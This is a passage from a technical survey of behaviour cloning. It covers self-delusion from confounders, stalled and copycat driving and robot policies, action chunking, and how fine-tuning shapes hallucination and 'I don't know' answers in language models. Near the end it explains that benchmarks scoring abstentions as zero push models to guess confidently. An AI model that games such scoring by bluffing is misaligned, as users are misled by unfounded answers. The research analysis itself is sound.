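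In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this error self-delusion. Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows which is which always opens the box with the prize. A model of the expert's behaviour that cannot tell which is which has to pick a box at random. In the model's data, the opened box always held the prize, so the model then predicts a prize with certainty when the correct probability is 50%.

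The error comes from a confounder, a hidden variable that influences two others and so creates a correlation between them. Here the confounder is the location of the prize, which determined both the expert's choice and what the expert found. The learner's own choice has no such connection to the prize. Ortega and colleagues therefore distinguish conditioning on an action, which treats it as evidence of what the actor knew, from intervening, written $do(a)$, which does not. A learner should condition on its observations and treat its own actions as interventions.

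A five-armed bandit illustrates the difference. It is a row of five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The learner pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. If it treats its pull as an intervention, the probability that arm 3 is the best falls from 1/5 to 1/13. If it instead conditions on the pull as if the expert had chosen it, the probability rises to 1/3. The missing payout divides the odds of arm 3 against any other arm by three, but the supposed expert choice multiplies them by six. Under conditioning, each further failure on arm 3 therefore doubles those odds again.

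Ortega and colleagues published three twenty-round runs each for conditioning and intervention. In two of the conditioning runs, the agent mostly repeated a wrong arm, while in all three intervention runs it moved towards the best arm. These six runs illustrate the problem but are too few to show how common it is.

More recordings do not solve this problem, because the learner needs an expert's label for the situation that follows its own mistaken first move. In the corridor, every recording that begins with "right" comes from an episode with the goal on the right, so none shows what an expert would do after stepping right when the goal is on the left. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the learner act during training while an expert who knows the goal supplies the correct action. This is on-policy labelling, but for a reason other than covariate shift. They also note that the delusion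 has little effect when the observations reveal the hidden variable.

In the corridor, however, self-delusion can be useful. The offline learner commits to one side, as a good search does, and finds the goal in 10 steps in half of the episodes. In the other half, it reaches an empty end, a view that no recording contains, so the training data does not determine what it does next. If it turns back, it averages 19 steps, compared with 91 for the on-policy learner. If it keeps repeating its last move, it never finds the goal in those episodes.

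None of this happens with recordings of the default-right expert. Its first move is "right" wherever the goal is, so a learner that conditions on that move draws no false conclusion about the goal. The offline learner also sees the expert turn back at the empty end. When goals are evenly split, copying the default is safer and faster than copying the better-informed expert.

A learner's self-delusion can also concern which expert it is copying instead of where the goal is. MATS, an AI safety research training programme, lists a paper on a related problem called predictor-policy incoherence, in which the confounder is the model's implicit guess about which policy produced the actions so far. The three annotators with different defaults are a simple example if they all label the same building. A learner without memory mixes their answers at every step, while one with memory mixes them only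 in its first action. It then treats that action as evidence of which annotator it is copying and keeps to that annotator's default while the goal is out of view.

### When history closes the gap

A learner can sometimes discover a privileged expert's extra information during an episode. In the corridor, the learner knows as much as the expert once it has seen either end. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, by Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), studies problems where a hidden context, such as the goal's position, stays fixed throughout an episode and the learner can work it out from its history.

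The paper compares two ways of inferring the context $c$ from a history $h_t$ of states and actions:

$$p_{\text{off}}(c \mid h_t) \propto p(c) \prod_{i<t} E_i(c)\, M_i(c)$$

$$p_{\text{on}}(c \mid h_t) \propto p(c) \prod_{i<t} M_i(c)$$

Here $p(c)$ is the probability of the context before the episode starts, and $M_i(c)$ is the probability of the state that followed step $i$, given the context and that step's state and action. The off-policy version, which corresponds to cloning from recordings, has an extra factor $E_i(c)$, the probability that the expert would have taken the action at step $i$ in that context. This factor is the false evidence in self-delusion. For an expert with a default, $E_i(c)$ is the same for every context that is still possible, so it cancels and the two formulas agree.

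Swamy and colleagues tested the on-policy and off-policy learners on a five-armed bandit, varying how often the expert erred and how often the feedback was wrong. They ran 100 trials of 2,000 steps at each setting. The on-policy learner matched the expert wherever the feedback contained any information. The off-policy learner matched the expert in some settings, but in others it picked an arm at random and repeated it until the end, which is right one time in five. A small change in either error rate could decide whether it succeeded or failed.

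The earlier bandit example may explain why. Because the expert is right 60% of the time, each repeated pull makes an arm seem six times more likely to be the best, while a failure makes it seem only three times less likely. If the best arm paid out 95% of the time and the others 5%, a failure would make the arm seem 19 times less likely, enough to overcome the false evidence from the repeated pull.

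The general result concerns the average imitation gap, the difference in reward per step between the expert and the learner. As the episode grows longer, the gap for an on-policy learner is at most

$$\epsilon_{\text{on}}(\infty) \cdot H$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{on}}(\infty)$ is the learner's remaining mismatch with the expert late in the episode, and $H$ limits what the expert would lose in recovering from one mistake. In the corridor, a wrong step costs two steps. The bound for an off-policy learner instead adds up its errors over all steps, including early ones, and the paper proves that some problems exist in which such a learner really does pay for its early errors throughout the episode.

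Averaging reward over a very long episode gives little weight to the time spent searching. Suppose the corridor agent earns 1 for every step at the goal in an episode of 10,000 steps. The coin-flipping learner arrives about 81 steps later than the privileged expert and loses less than 1% of the reward. In an episode of 100 steps, it would lose most of the reward. The guarantee also requires that the learner can recover from its mistakes, but opening a poisoned door ends the episode before the learner can use what it finds there.

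In two simulated running tasks, Swamy and colleagues told the expert a target speed that changed between episodes. In the task with HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the learner was told only whether it was above or below the target. In the task with the four-legged Ant, the learner was told the target at step 200. Giving cloned learners the last five steps of history made them worse in both tasks, while learners trained with DAgger did not decline sharply and predicted the expert's actions better in the long run. Each result comes from four runs. The experts had no default, so the experiments test how learners use history rather than whether they inherit a known convention.

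History helps less when the hidden information is brief. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of a driver who responds to car horns but is recorded without sound. A horn may affect one decision and leave no trace in later images, unlike a goal that persists. The paper gives an algorithm that uses a causal diagram of the task to determine whether a learner can imitate an expert who observes different variables. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) present a complete graphical condition for cloning to reach the expert's performance in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*.

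The special difficulty disappears if the history contains everything the expert knew. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) proves that the gap is then again of order $T^2\epsilon$, as in ordinary cloning. A same-view expert with a default meets this condition from the first step. Adding memory to its learner cannot weaken the default, and in the corridor it turns a learner that gets stuck at cell 9 into an exact copy of the expert.

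## Idle and repeated actions in driving, robots and games

Imitation-learned agents often extend an expert's default action to situations where it is wrong. A simulated car stays still after the light turns green, or a robot hovers over an object and never grasps it. The default ("brake", "wait") was harmless where the expert used it. The learner may misapply it because it relies on a misleading cue, repeats its own previous action, or falls back to a constant output when the input is unfamiliar.

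In nearly all the research on these failures, the learner can see its goal or receives directions to it. None of the experiments below had an expert with a known default for a hidden goal. They show how idle and repeated actions spread, so they are relevant to inherited defaults but don't test them directly.

### The inertia problem in driving

In 2019, Codevilla, López and colleagues trained driving policies in CARLA, a driving simulator, and described the results in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. The expert was a program that had access to the exact position of every car and pedestrian. The learner received a camera image, its own speed and a route command such as "take the next right", so it did not have to search for its destination.

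Suppose a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds, recorded at 10 frames per second. This produces 300 frames with zero speed and no throttle. After the light changes, there may be 3 frames with zero speed and some throttle before the speed reading rises. A rule that ignores the image and assigns "no throttle" a probability of 99% at zero speed has an average cross-entropy loss of only about 0.056 on these frames. Learning to recognize the light's color could reduce the loss by at most that amount, so training only weakly favors it.

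Codevilla and colleagues trained their policy on the absolute error of the controls instead of cross-entropy. The single prediction that minimises absolute error is the median of the labels, and the median of 300 zeros and 3 positive values is exactly zero. A learner that relied on speed alone would therefore apply no throttle whenever its speed was zero, so once it had stopped for any reason, it would never start again.

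The researchers called this the inertia problem. They counted a failed episode as an inertia failure if the car stood still without using the throttle for at least 8 seconds before time ran out. They trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and those trained on more data failed this way more often. In most conditions the 10-hour policies completed the most routes. The paper's explanation is that extra hours mostly add more common behaviour, including waiting.

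As a partial remedy, the researchers also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image. This encourages it to pick up visual signs of how fast the car should be going, such as free road ahead or the state of a traffic light, and to depend less on the speed reading. In an unfamiliar town with unfamiliar weather, the share of completed routes rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads, from 54% to 56% in moderate traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. Some cars still got stuck, and because these figures count all failures, including collisions, they do not show how much of the gain came from less idling.

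The random seed also affected how the networks drove. Of two networks trained with the same data and settings but different seeds, one tended to stop even when there was no danger. The expert's labels alone therefore do not determine how idle a learner becomes.

### Causal confusion

Low speed is partly a result of braking, but the stalled car brakes in response to it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) named this kind of error, in which a learner relies on something that merely accompanies the expert's action instead of on its cause. The paper's example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. If the dashboard is in the image, the learner can predict braking from the light and ignore the pedestrian in the road. When it drives on its own, it brakes only if the light is already on, but the light comes on only when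 it brakes. A learner with the dashboard masked out drives better, even though it has less information.

The researchers tested this by adding such a cue to five tasks: the hill-climbing puzzle MountainCar, a one-legged simulated robot called Hopper, and three Atari games. One group of learners received the expert's previous action, either as an extra number in the input or as a digit printed on the game screen. The other group had the same demonstrations and kind of network, but received either random noise instead of the number or the game screen without the digit.

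Both groups predicted the expert's actions on held-out recordings almost perfectly. When they acted on their own, the group with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward, or never earned it. In Pong, this group had the lower prediction loss on held-out recordings but played worse. An agent can therefore have a low validation loss even if it relies on a misleading cue or has inherited a default action.

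The researchers added the cue themselves here, but de Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from an earlier driving study by Wang and colleagues in which the cue arose naturally. Giving a policy the car's past positions improved its predictions on held-out recordings, reducing perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 0.989 to 0.834. But when the policy drove, its distance score fell from 269 to 145 and its average number of collisions rose from 3.4 to 6.5, although the collision counts varied widely.

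Letting the learner act can expose the confusion, because its mistakes lead to situations where the cue no longer predicts the right action. On-policy labelling does this, but slowly. DAgger needed hundreds of expert labels in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to reach rewards similar to those of the researchers' own method. Their method trained one network to imitate the expert using any subset of the inputs, then tried different subsets in the environment to find which earned the most reward. It needed only tens of episodes in these two tasks.

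### Copying the previous action

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) studied the most common form of this confusion in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They describe a driver who brakes at a red light for many frames and then applies the throttle for many frames. A rule that repeats the previous action predicts every label correctly except the one where the driver switches from brake to throttle. The rule recovers after that mistake on recordings because the previous action there is always the expert's. A learner that follows the rule while driving repeats its own previous action, so once it brakes, it never stops braking.

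The paper calls this the copycat problem and predicts it when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the learner can work out the previous action from its recent observations, as a learner with memory can. Copying the previous action fails when the expert was responding to something other than its own previous action, but it is not always a mistake. In the corridor, the learner had to know its previous move to tell the way out from the way back, because the expert's own search followed the same rule.

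A default action makes the first condition easy to meet because it produces long runs of the same label. Suppose the maze program outputs "right" for 20 steps, then sees the green square and outputs "up" for 5. Repeating the previous label is correct on 23 of the 24 steps after the first. A learner that adopted this rule would keep outputting "right" after the square appeared, extending the default to steps where the expert never used it. This follows from the two conditions, but Wen and colleagues did not test such an expert.

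Their experiments used six simulated bodies, including walkers and a reaching arm. The expert had learned with full information, while the learner received joint positions from the last two time steps but no velocities. To measure repetition, the researchers trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. The network's error was lower on the learner's behaviour than on the expert's in all six tasks, by a factor of about 8 for Hopper and 38 for a simulated humanoid. The learner earned the smallest share of the expert's reward in the tasks where its actions had become most predictable. Some learners controlling HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner, never started moving.

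Even so, the second observation raised the average reward in five of the six tasks. In HalfCheetah, the average rose from −38 to 820, compared with 1,336 for the expert. The learner needed the velocity, which can be inferred from two positions, but so can the previous action.

The researchers therefore tried to remove only the unhelpful part of the history. They trained a second network to recover the previous action from the learner's internal features and the current action, and trained the learner to prevent this. The learner could still keep any information the two actions shared. In Walker2d, a two-legged walking task, the learner's average reward rose from 592 to 1,296. DAgger reached 2,170 with 1,000 expert labels, and the expert scored 2,428, so access to an expert helped much more than using the old recordings better.

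### Drift towards a constant

A default can spread without any cue or memory. Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, describe a tendency of network outputs to move towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. A natural candidate for the constant is the output that would give the lowest training loss if the network had to ignore its input. With cross-entropy, that is the overall frequency of each label:

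$$q(a) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[a_j = a]$$

Here $M$ is the number of records and $\mathbf{1}[a_j = a]$ is 1 if record $j$ has label $a$ and 0 otherwise. This is the earlier average over look-alike states, taken as if all observations looked alike.

In the maze data, 60 of 100 labels are "right" because of the default. If the other 40 are spread evenly over the four moves, 10 more are "right", for a total of 70%. Suppose the learner is then placed in a building with unfamiliar walls and lighting, with the green square in plain view on the left. If its output drifts all the way to the constant, it moves right 70% of the time, although the expert would have computed a path to the left. Without the default, the constant would be 25% for each move.

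With continuous actions, the constant an agent falls back on depends on the loss, which gives the mean of the labels for squared error and the median for absolute error. If half of a robot's recorded commands are +1 and half are −1, their mean is 0, so a robot trained with squared error may freeze in an unfamiliar place even though the expert never stood still.

The drift is only a tendency, because the training loss does not determine the output on inputs absent from the data. When a car stops in a new town, it is also hard to tell whether the cause is this drift or the inertia problem. Placing the car at a standstill on a familiar street with a green light would help distinguish them. A policy that relies on its speed reading would stay stopped there too, while one whose output had drifted because of the unfamiliar surroundings should drive off.

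### Pauses in human demonstrations

Robots trained on human demonstrations also get stuck even when everything they need is in view. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who steers a robot arm to a drawer handle, stops for several steps, perhaps to check the grip, and then pulls. The image hardly changes during the pause, so a policy that sees only the current image cannot tell how long the pause has lasted.

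If the pause lasts 10 steps and the eleventh label is "pull", the learner's best prediction for this view is "wait" with a probability of 10/11. If it always takes the most probable action, it waits forever. If it samples, it waits 10 steps on average, but in about 6% of attempts it waits 30 steps or more. This is the same averaging result as with an unseen goal, except that the drawer is visible and the hidden variable is elapsed time.

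Robot developers usually avoid such stalls with action chunking. The policy predicts a sequence of actions from one observation, and the robot carries out some or all of them before the next observation. In the drawer example, any 11 consecutive recorded actions that begin during the pause include the pull, so a robot that carries out 11 predicted actions in a row gets past the pause.

### Competing explanations for action chunking

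Lazzati and colleagues tested three other common explanations for the success of chunking. Chunks might reproduce people's smooth, connected movements. They might reduce the number of decisions in an episode, giving errors fewer opportunities to build up. Or predicting several actions might teach the network better features.

To test these, the researchers used a delayed policy, which bases each action on an observation from several steps earlier. Like an ordinary policy, it chooses one action at every step rather than committing to a sequence. The table gives success rates in percent, using the best chunk length or delay for each set of tasks. Libero and Robomimic are collections of simulated robot tasks with human demonstrations.

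| Tasks | Current observation only | Action chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero, a fixed delay did about as well as chunking or better, which counts against all three explanations. An old observation can indicate when a pause should end because it shows the arm before it stopped. It also comes from a time when the learner had strayed less from the expert's path. On Tool Hang, a fixed delay recovered only half of the gain. Choosing a random delay at each step recovered most of the rest, and Lazzati and colleagues conclude that a chunked policy works partly like an ensemble, a group of predictors whose errors differ. Their rejection of the first explanation applies to robots that receive 15 to 20 commands per second. At 50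 to 60 per second, delayed policies could not match chunking, and committing to short sequences helped.

Lazzati and colleagues measured the pauses and other memory-dependent habits in the demonstrations but did not vary them. For each Libero-90 task, they compared how well the current observation predicted the person's action with how well the best earlier observation did. If the earlier one predicts much better, that suggests the person was relying on memory. The size of this advantage correlated little with how much chunking helped, so such habits seemed to explain only part of chunking's success.

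Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) reached a stronger conclusion in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* by changing the expert. Their main task was to pick up a table leg and screw it into a table top. One scripted expert chose its actions from the current and previous states only. A second version also aimed for slightly shifted waypoints chosen before the episode, waited up to 16 steps between phases, and repeated its alignment movements up to three times. The learner saw two frames and predicted 15 actions.

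Learners trained on the plain expert did best when they predicted again after every action, while those trained on the modified expert or on people did best when they carried out several actions before predicting again. With short sequences, these learners hovered over the leg or kept realigning it, and never went on to grasp or insert it. According to Zeng and colleagues, the waits and repeated alignments did the most harm, because a learner cannot tell from two frames how long it has waited or how many times it has aligned the leg.

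The shifted waypoints are the closest case to an unseen goal, because the expert steers towards a target that the learner cannot observe. But the expert's labels change with that target, so they are privileged labels rather than a default action.

The researchers then added corrections, in which a person marked where a failed attempt had gone wrong and the expert took over from that point. Three rounds, with 40 corrections in each, fixed missed insertions and similar errors, but learners trained on the modified expert still hovered and repeated their alignment. The corrections contained the same waits and repetitions as the original demonstrations, much as the maze program's labels under DAgger contain more of its default action.

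A longer memory helped more. With 200 human demonstrations, a learner that saw 2 frames did best when it carried out six actions at a time, while one that saw 16 or 20 frames did best with one or two. With 1,000 demonstrations from the modified expert, the best long-memory policy succeeded in 93.2% of attempts, compared with 90.6% for the best short-memory policy.

The amount of data may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. When Zeng and colleagues used only 100 demonstrations, even learners trained on the plain expert did best with chunks of four actions, presumably because they more often reached situations the data did not cover. The Libero tasks come with 50 demonstrations each, so this benefit of chunking may have hidden the effect of the demonstrators' habits.

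### Experiments with unlimited data

*Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, October 2026) removes the shortage of data altogether. It introduces OCBench, a set of 28 simulated robot tasks, with a simulator fast enough to supply a learner with new demonstrations throughout training. The scripted experts imitate three properties of human demonstrations: their movements stay within narrow paths, each action depends on a plan made earlier, and they solve the same task in different ways, with occasional mistakes and recoveries.

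In two tasks with this endless supply, policies that chose one action at a time from the current state almost always failed, while policies that chose actions in chunks of 25 worked well. Because the supply was endless, a shortage of data cannot explain the failures. The researchers then had the expert make a new plan at every step, so that its actions no longer depended on earlier plans. This narrowed the gap but did not close it. The expert's memory is therefore only one cause of the failures. The weak correlation that Lazzati and colleagues found fits this conclusion better than it fits an explanation based on memory alone.

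Longer memory can also make performance worse. When Park and Levine gave their policies the last 25 states, the policies predicted the expert's actions more accurately but could perform worse, even with unlimited data. One explanation they consider is that the policies copy previous actions. Another is that a longer input is more likely to contain something unfamiliar. Zeng and colleagues used camera images, and in several tasks they processed recent and older frames separately and sometimes blanked out the recent ones during training. Park and Levine used exact object positions and 50 commands per second. Neither study shows which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

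OCBench is also relevant to the finding that training on more hours of driving can make a policy worse. Codevilla and colleagues attributed this to a lack of variety in the added data. Park and Levine compared policies trained on 10,000 and 50,000 episodes of a block-moving task, drawn from the same distribution, and the larger set gave slightly but reliably worse results. It also gave worse results with networks about four times as large, with 540 million parameters. More data can therefore make a policy worse even without skewed data or a lack of network capacity. However, Park and Levine measured success, not time spent idle, so their result does not rule out the original explanation for the stalled cars.

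### Removing "do nothing" labels

Developers sometimes delete idle steps before training. OpenAI removed null actions, steps with no key press or mouse movement, from the data for its Minecraft agent VPT. For OpenVLA, a robot policy that follows written instructions, its developers removed similar "no-op" steps from Libero demonstrations.

In the drawer example, deleting the 10 "wait" labels leaves "pull" as the only label for that view, which removes the stall. At the red light, the same filter would delete all 300 frames in which the car was right to stand still and keep the 3 in which it started, so the learner would train only on examples of driving off. Shortening long pauses instead of deleting them is a compromise. If 3 of the 10 "wait" labels remain, a learner that samples its actions waits 3 steps on average, but one that always takes the most probable action still waits forever.

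Deleting idle labels creates a different problem when the expert idles because it can't see the goal. The corridor expert labels bare floor "stay" whenever neither end is in view. Without those labels, the learner is no longer trained to stand still, but it also has no example of how to search. A default of "right" is harder to filter, because an engineer can tell it from a correct "right" only with a record of whether the expert could see the goal at each step.

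## Default answers in language models trained on demonstrations

In a language model, the answer "I don't know" is the counterpart of the robot's "stay" action. Developers usually build a chatbot by pretraining a network to predict a very large body of text, then fine-tuning it on questions paired with written answers. The second stage, supervised fine-tuning, is behaviour cloning. The question is the observation, the annotator's answer is the action, and training lowers the same logarithmic loss as in the maze. Lecture slides from the Swiss technical university EPFL also call the objective "behavior cloning".

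### Unknown answers as unseen goals

A language model can draw on the question and whatever its network retained from pretraining. If it retained nothing about where an obscure person was born, it is like the corridor agent that sees only bare floor. The comparison is imperfect because two obscure people have different names, so the model could memorise a separate answer for each, whereas the corridor agent has nothing to tell left from right. Memorised answers don't help with new names, though.

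According to Leo Gao's *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021), a model trained on human demonstrations can be expected to guess the information that the human had, then act as confidently as if it had observed that information itself, because the human in the training data had observed it.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, discussed how chatbots learn from demonstrations in a public lecture at Berkeley in April 2023. In his example, as The Decoder reported it, an annotator correctly answers "Solo" to a training question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film. If the model did not learn this fact in pretraining, the example teaches it to produce a film title when it has no basis for one. The opposite mistake, which The Decoder describes as training on incorrect answers, teaches a model to withhold information. In the simplest case, an annotator writes "I don't know" for a question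 that the model could have answered.

Annotators can't easily avoid either mistake, because they don't know which facts the model has learned. Schulman expected the same problem when another model writes the answers. A small model trained on ChatGPT's output would learn to answer questions that only ChatGPT had the information to answer, so it would make things up more often. He proposed including examples that express uncertainty, then using reinforcement learning to teach the model when to express it.

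The annotator who writes "Solo" is a privileged expert, whose labels change with the hidden fact. If an annotator somehow wrote "I don't know" for exactly the questions the model can't answer, that answer would be a default action.

### Changing the labels on unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) built both kinds of expert in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. Their experiment therefore directly tests whether a learner inherits a known default, although in question answering rather than in a search for a goal.

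The researchers used Llama 2 7B, a small open model, and first measured how unfamiliar each question was to the pretrained version. For TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, they sampled 12 answers per question and called the question unfamiliar if more than 6 were wrong. For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with options A to D, they called a question unfamiliar if the model gave the correct letter a probability below about 70%. "Unfamiliar" therefore includes many questions that the model could partly answer.

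Their hypothesis is that a model lowers its loss on unfamiliar questions by learning one "blind guess" for all of them:

$$q^* = \arg\min_{q} \sum_{j \in U} \ell(q, a_j)$$

Here $U$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $a_j$ is the label of example $j$, $\ell$ is the loss on one example, and $q$ is a single set of answer probabilities used for every question in $U$. With cross-entropy, the solution is the frequency of each label among the unfamiliar examples. This is the averaging result again, with all unfamiliar questions treated as one observation. (In the networks that drift towards a constant on strange inputs, the constant reflects the whole training set.)

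Two models were trained on MMLU questions, half of them familiar and half unfamiliar. The first model's labels were spread evenly over the four letters for both kinds of question. The second model's labels on unfamiliar questions were 50% B and 50% C. On those questions, assigning equal probability to all four letters gives a cross-entropy loss of 1.386, while splitting the probability equally between B and C gives 0.693, so learning the skew lowered the second model's loss. On new questions, both models favoured the correct letter when the question was familiar. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread and the second's approached half B and half C.

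The TriviaQA experiment compared three sets of labels:

- True answers throughout. The model gave more and more wrong answers as questions became less familiar.
- "I don't know" on the unfamiliar questions and true answers on the rest. The model increasingly replied "I don't know" to new unfamiliar questions.
- The same number of "I don't know" labels, placed at random. The model's answers did not shift towards "I don't know" as questions became less familiar.

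The third set is the important control for the number of "I don't know" labels. The second and third models behaved differently, so that number was not all that mattered. The second model had learned both what the expert's default was and when the expert used it.

Kang and colleagues published these results only as plots, without exact values, for one model fine-tuned on one task at a time. They note that their account best fits entirely unfamiliar questions, and that many real questions are partly familiar.

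A reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning, can also inherit a default. When the unfamiliar examples in its training data all had high scores, the reward model gave high scores to unfamiliar answers, whether true or false. Kang and colleagues avoided this by training the reward model on Llama's own answers. On unfamiliar subjects, these answers were mostly wrong and so had low scores. With this reward model, 64% of the facts in generated biographies were true, compared with 53% for a reward model trained on another system's answers and 47% for supervised fine-tuning alone. For plot summaries, the figures were 80%, 54% and 45%.

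### Fine-tuning on new facts

Schulman's argument also implies that training a model on correct but unfamiliar answers should damage it. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this with Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked the pretrained model each question 170 times, using ten different prompts, and counted a fact as unknown if no answer was correct. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

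The models learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped at the point of best validation accuracy, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm, since the models had memorised few of them. The harm came with longer training. Across all runs, a simple linear formula predicted test accuracy well ($R^2 = 0.86$):

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

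Here $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown facts that the model had fitted, each as a share of the training set. In the most extreme case, where the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy fell from 37.5% at the best stopping point to 25.8% after 50 passes. On facts that the pretrained model had reliably answered correctly, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

Gekhman and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learns to give answers its knowledge doesn't support. Performance also fell on kinds of question absent from the training data. But a greater readiness to guess cannot explain the fall by itself. A model trained on half known and half unknown facts answered every test question at both stopping points and still got worse, so something must have interfered with facts it already had.

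Later work supports this. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a 2025 finding by Sun and colleagues that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. It also criticizes the earlier studies for mixing different types of knowledge in training and mostly testing question answering without reference texts. Gekhman and colleagues used only one model, but they cite a study by Ren and colleagues that agreed with theirs and used multiple-choice questions and shorter training. Meta's developers acted on this concern by aligning the fine-tuning examples for Llama 3 with what the model had learned in pretraining.

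Gekhman and colleagues then replaced the answers to the unknown half of the mixed dataset with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, but it answered only 58.7% of them. Converting the reported figures into shares of all test questions shows the cost:

| Training labels for unknown facts | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers, best stopping point | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
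| "I don't know", best stopping point | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| True answers, 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know", 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

The relabelled model made far fewer errors, but it also gave fewer correct answers. It seems to withhold some answers it knows, even when the labels match its knowledge about as closely as 170 attempts per question allow. The model has to learn which questions it can answer, and it learns this imperfectly.

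### The "can't answer" circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025), Anthropic's researchers used attribution graphs to look for this line inside a finished chatbot, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke the network's activity into features, which are patterns that tend to respond to one recognisable thing, and traced which features raise or lower the probability of a particular output word.

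When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him. A graph of the features that contributed to the first word of the apology included a group of "can't answer" features. These received input from features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and the assistant, so the "can't answer" response appears to be on by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened it. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppressed the response, and the model answered "Basketball".

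The researchers then changed the features directly. Strengthening the "known answer" features in the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Weakening them in the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified". These interventions are stronger evidence than the graphs because they show that changing the features changes the answer.

The same circuit may explain some errors. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave a famous one he had not written. Its "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because it recognised his name. When these features were substantially weakened, the model declined to answer.

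Some results fitted less well. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to stop the model answering about Jordan. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and the researchers conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) had already found internal directions for known and unknown entities in another model family. Changing activity along these directions could make a model refuse questions about familiar entities or invent attributes of unknown ones. A follow-up, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, found that such features are shared between languages and spread over layers 4 to 10 of that open model. Steering still worked in Arabic, where the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, so the features do not depend on the stored fact being true.

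This evidence doesn't show where Haiku's default came from. Without the conversation format, the same model completed a sentence about Batkin's sport with "Pickleball", and the researchers attribute the change in behaviour to fine-tuning. They did not trace it to particular training examples. Annotators may have written "I don't know" for obscure people, or a reward may have favoured declining over a wrong answer. "Default" also has a different meaning here, namely a response that is always on until recognition suppresses it. If every training label for an unknown person were "I don't know", a network could fit those labels with such a response or with one that is off until an unfamiliar name triggers it.

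### Guessing as a result of scoring

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a different explanation for why chatbots still guess. Only the second half of its argument is an alternative to the imitation explanation.

Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one it hasn't learned. The paper proves that if a pretrained model is well calibrated and each question has many possible wrong answers, its error rate on such facts is at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. These errors result from fitting text by people who knew the birthdays, which agrees with the averaging account.

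Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday then earns 1/365 of a point on average, while declining earns nothing. Declining is therefore never the best choice, however uncertain the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined scored answers this way. Developers who train or select models for high scores will therefore tend to get models that guess.

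The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $p$ then expects

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p > t$. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points.

The ranking of Gekhman and colleagues' models depends on the scoring rule. At the best stopping point, the model that always answers has an accuracy of 43.0, compared with 36.3 for the model that outputs "I don't know". When one point is deducted for each error, the first model scores −14.0 and the second 13.9. A developer who chose between them by accuracy would therefore choose the model that always answers, even if neither had received a reward in training.

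Santosh Vempala, a co-author, calls the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk with the same title. The survey of benchmarks shows that the incentive exists but does not measure how much guessing it causes. The two explanations can also overlap, because a human habit can reach the model through its scores. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers often prefer confident ones to hedged ones, and reward models inherit this preference.

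### Telling the two explanations apart

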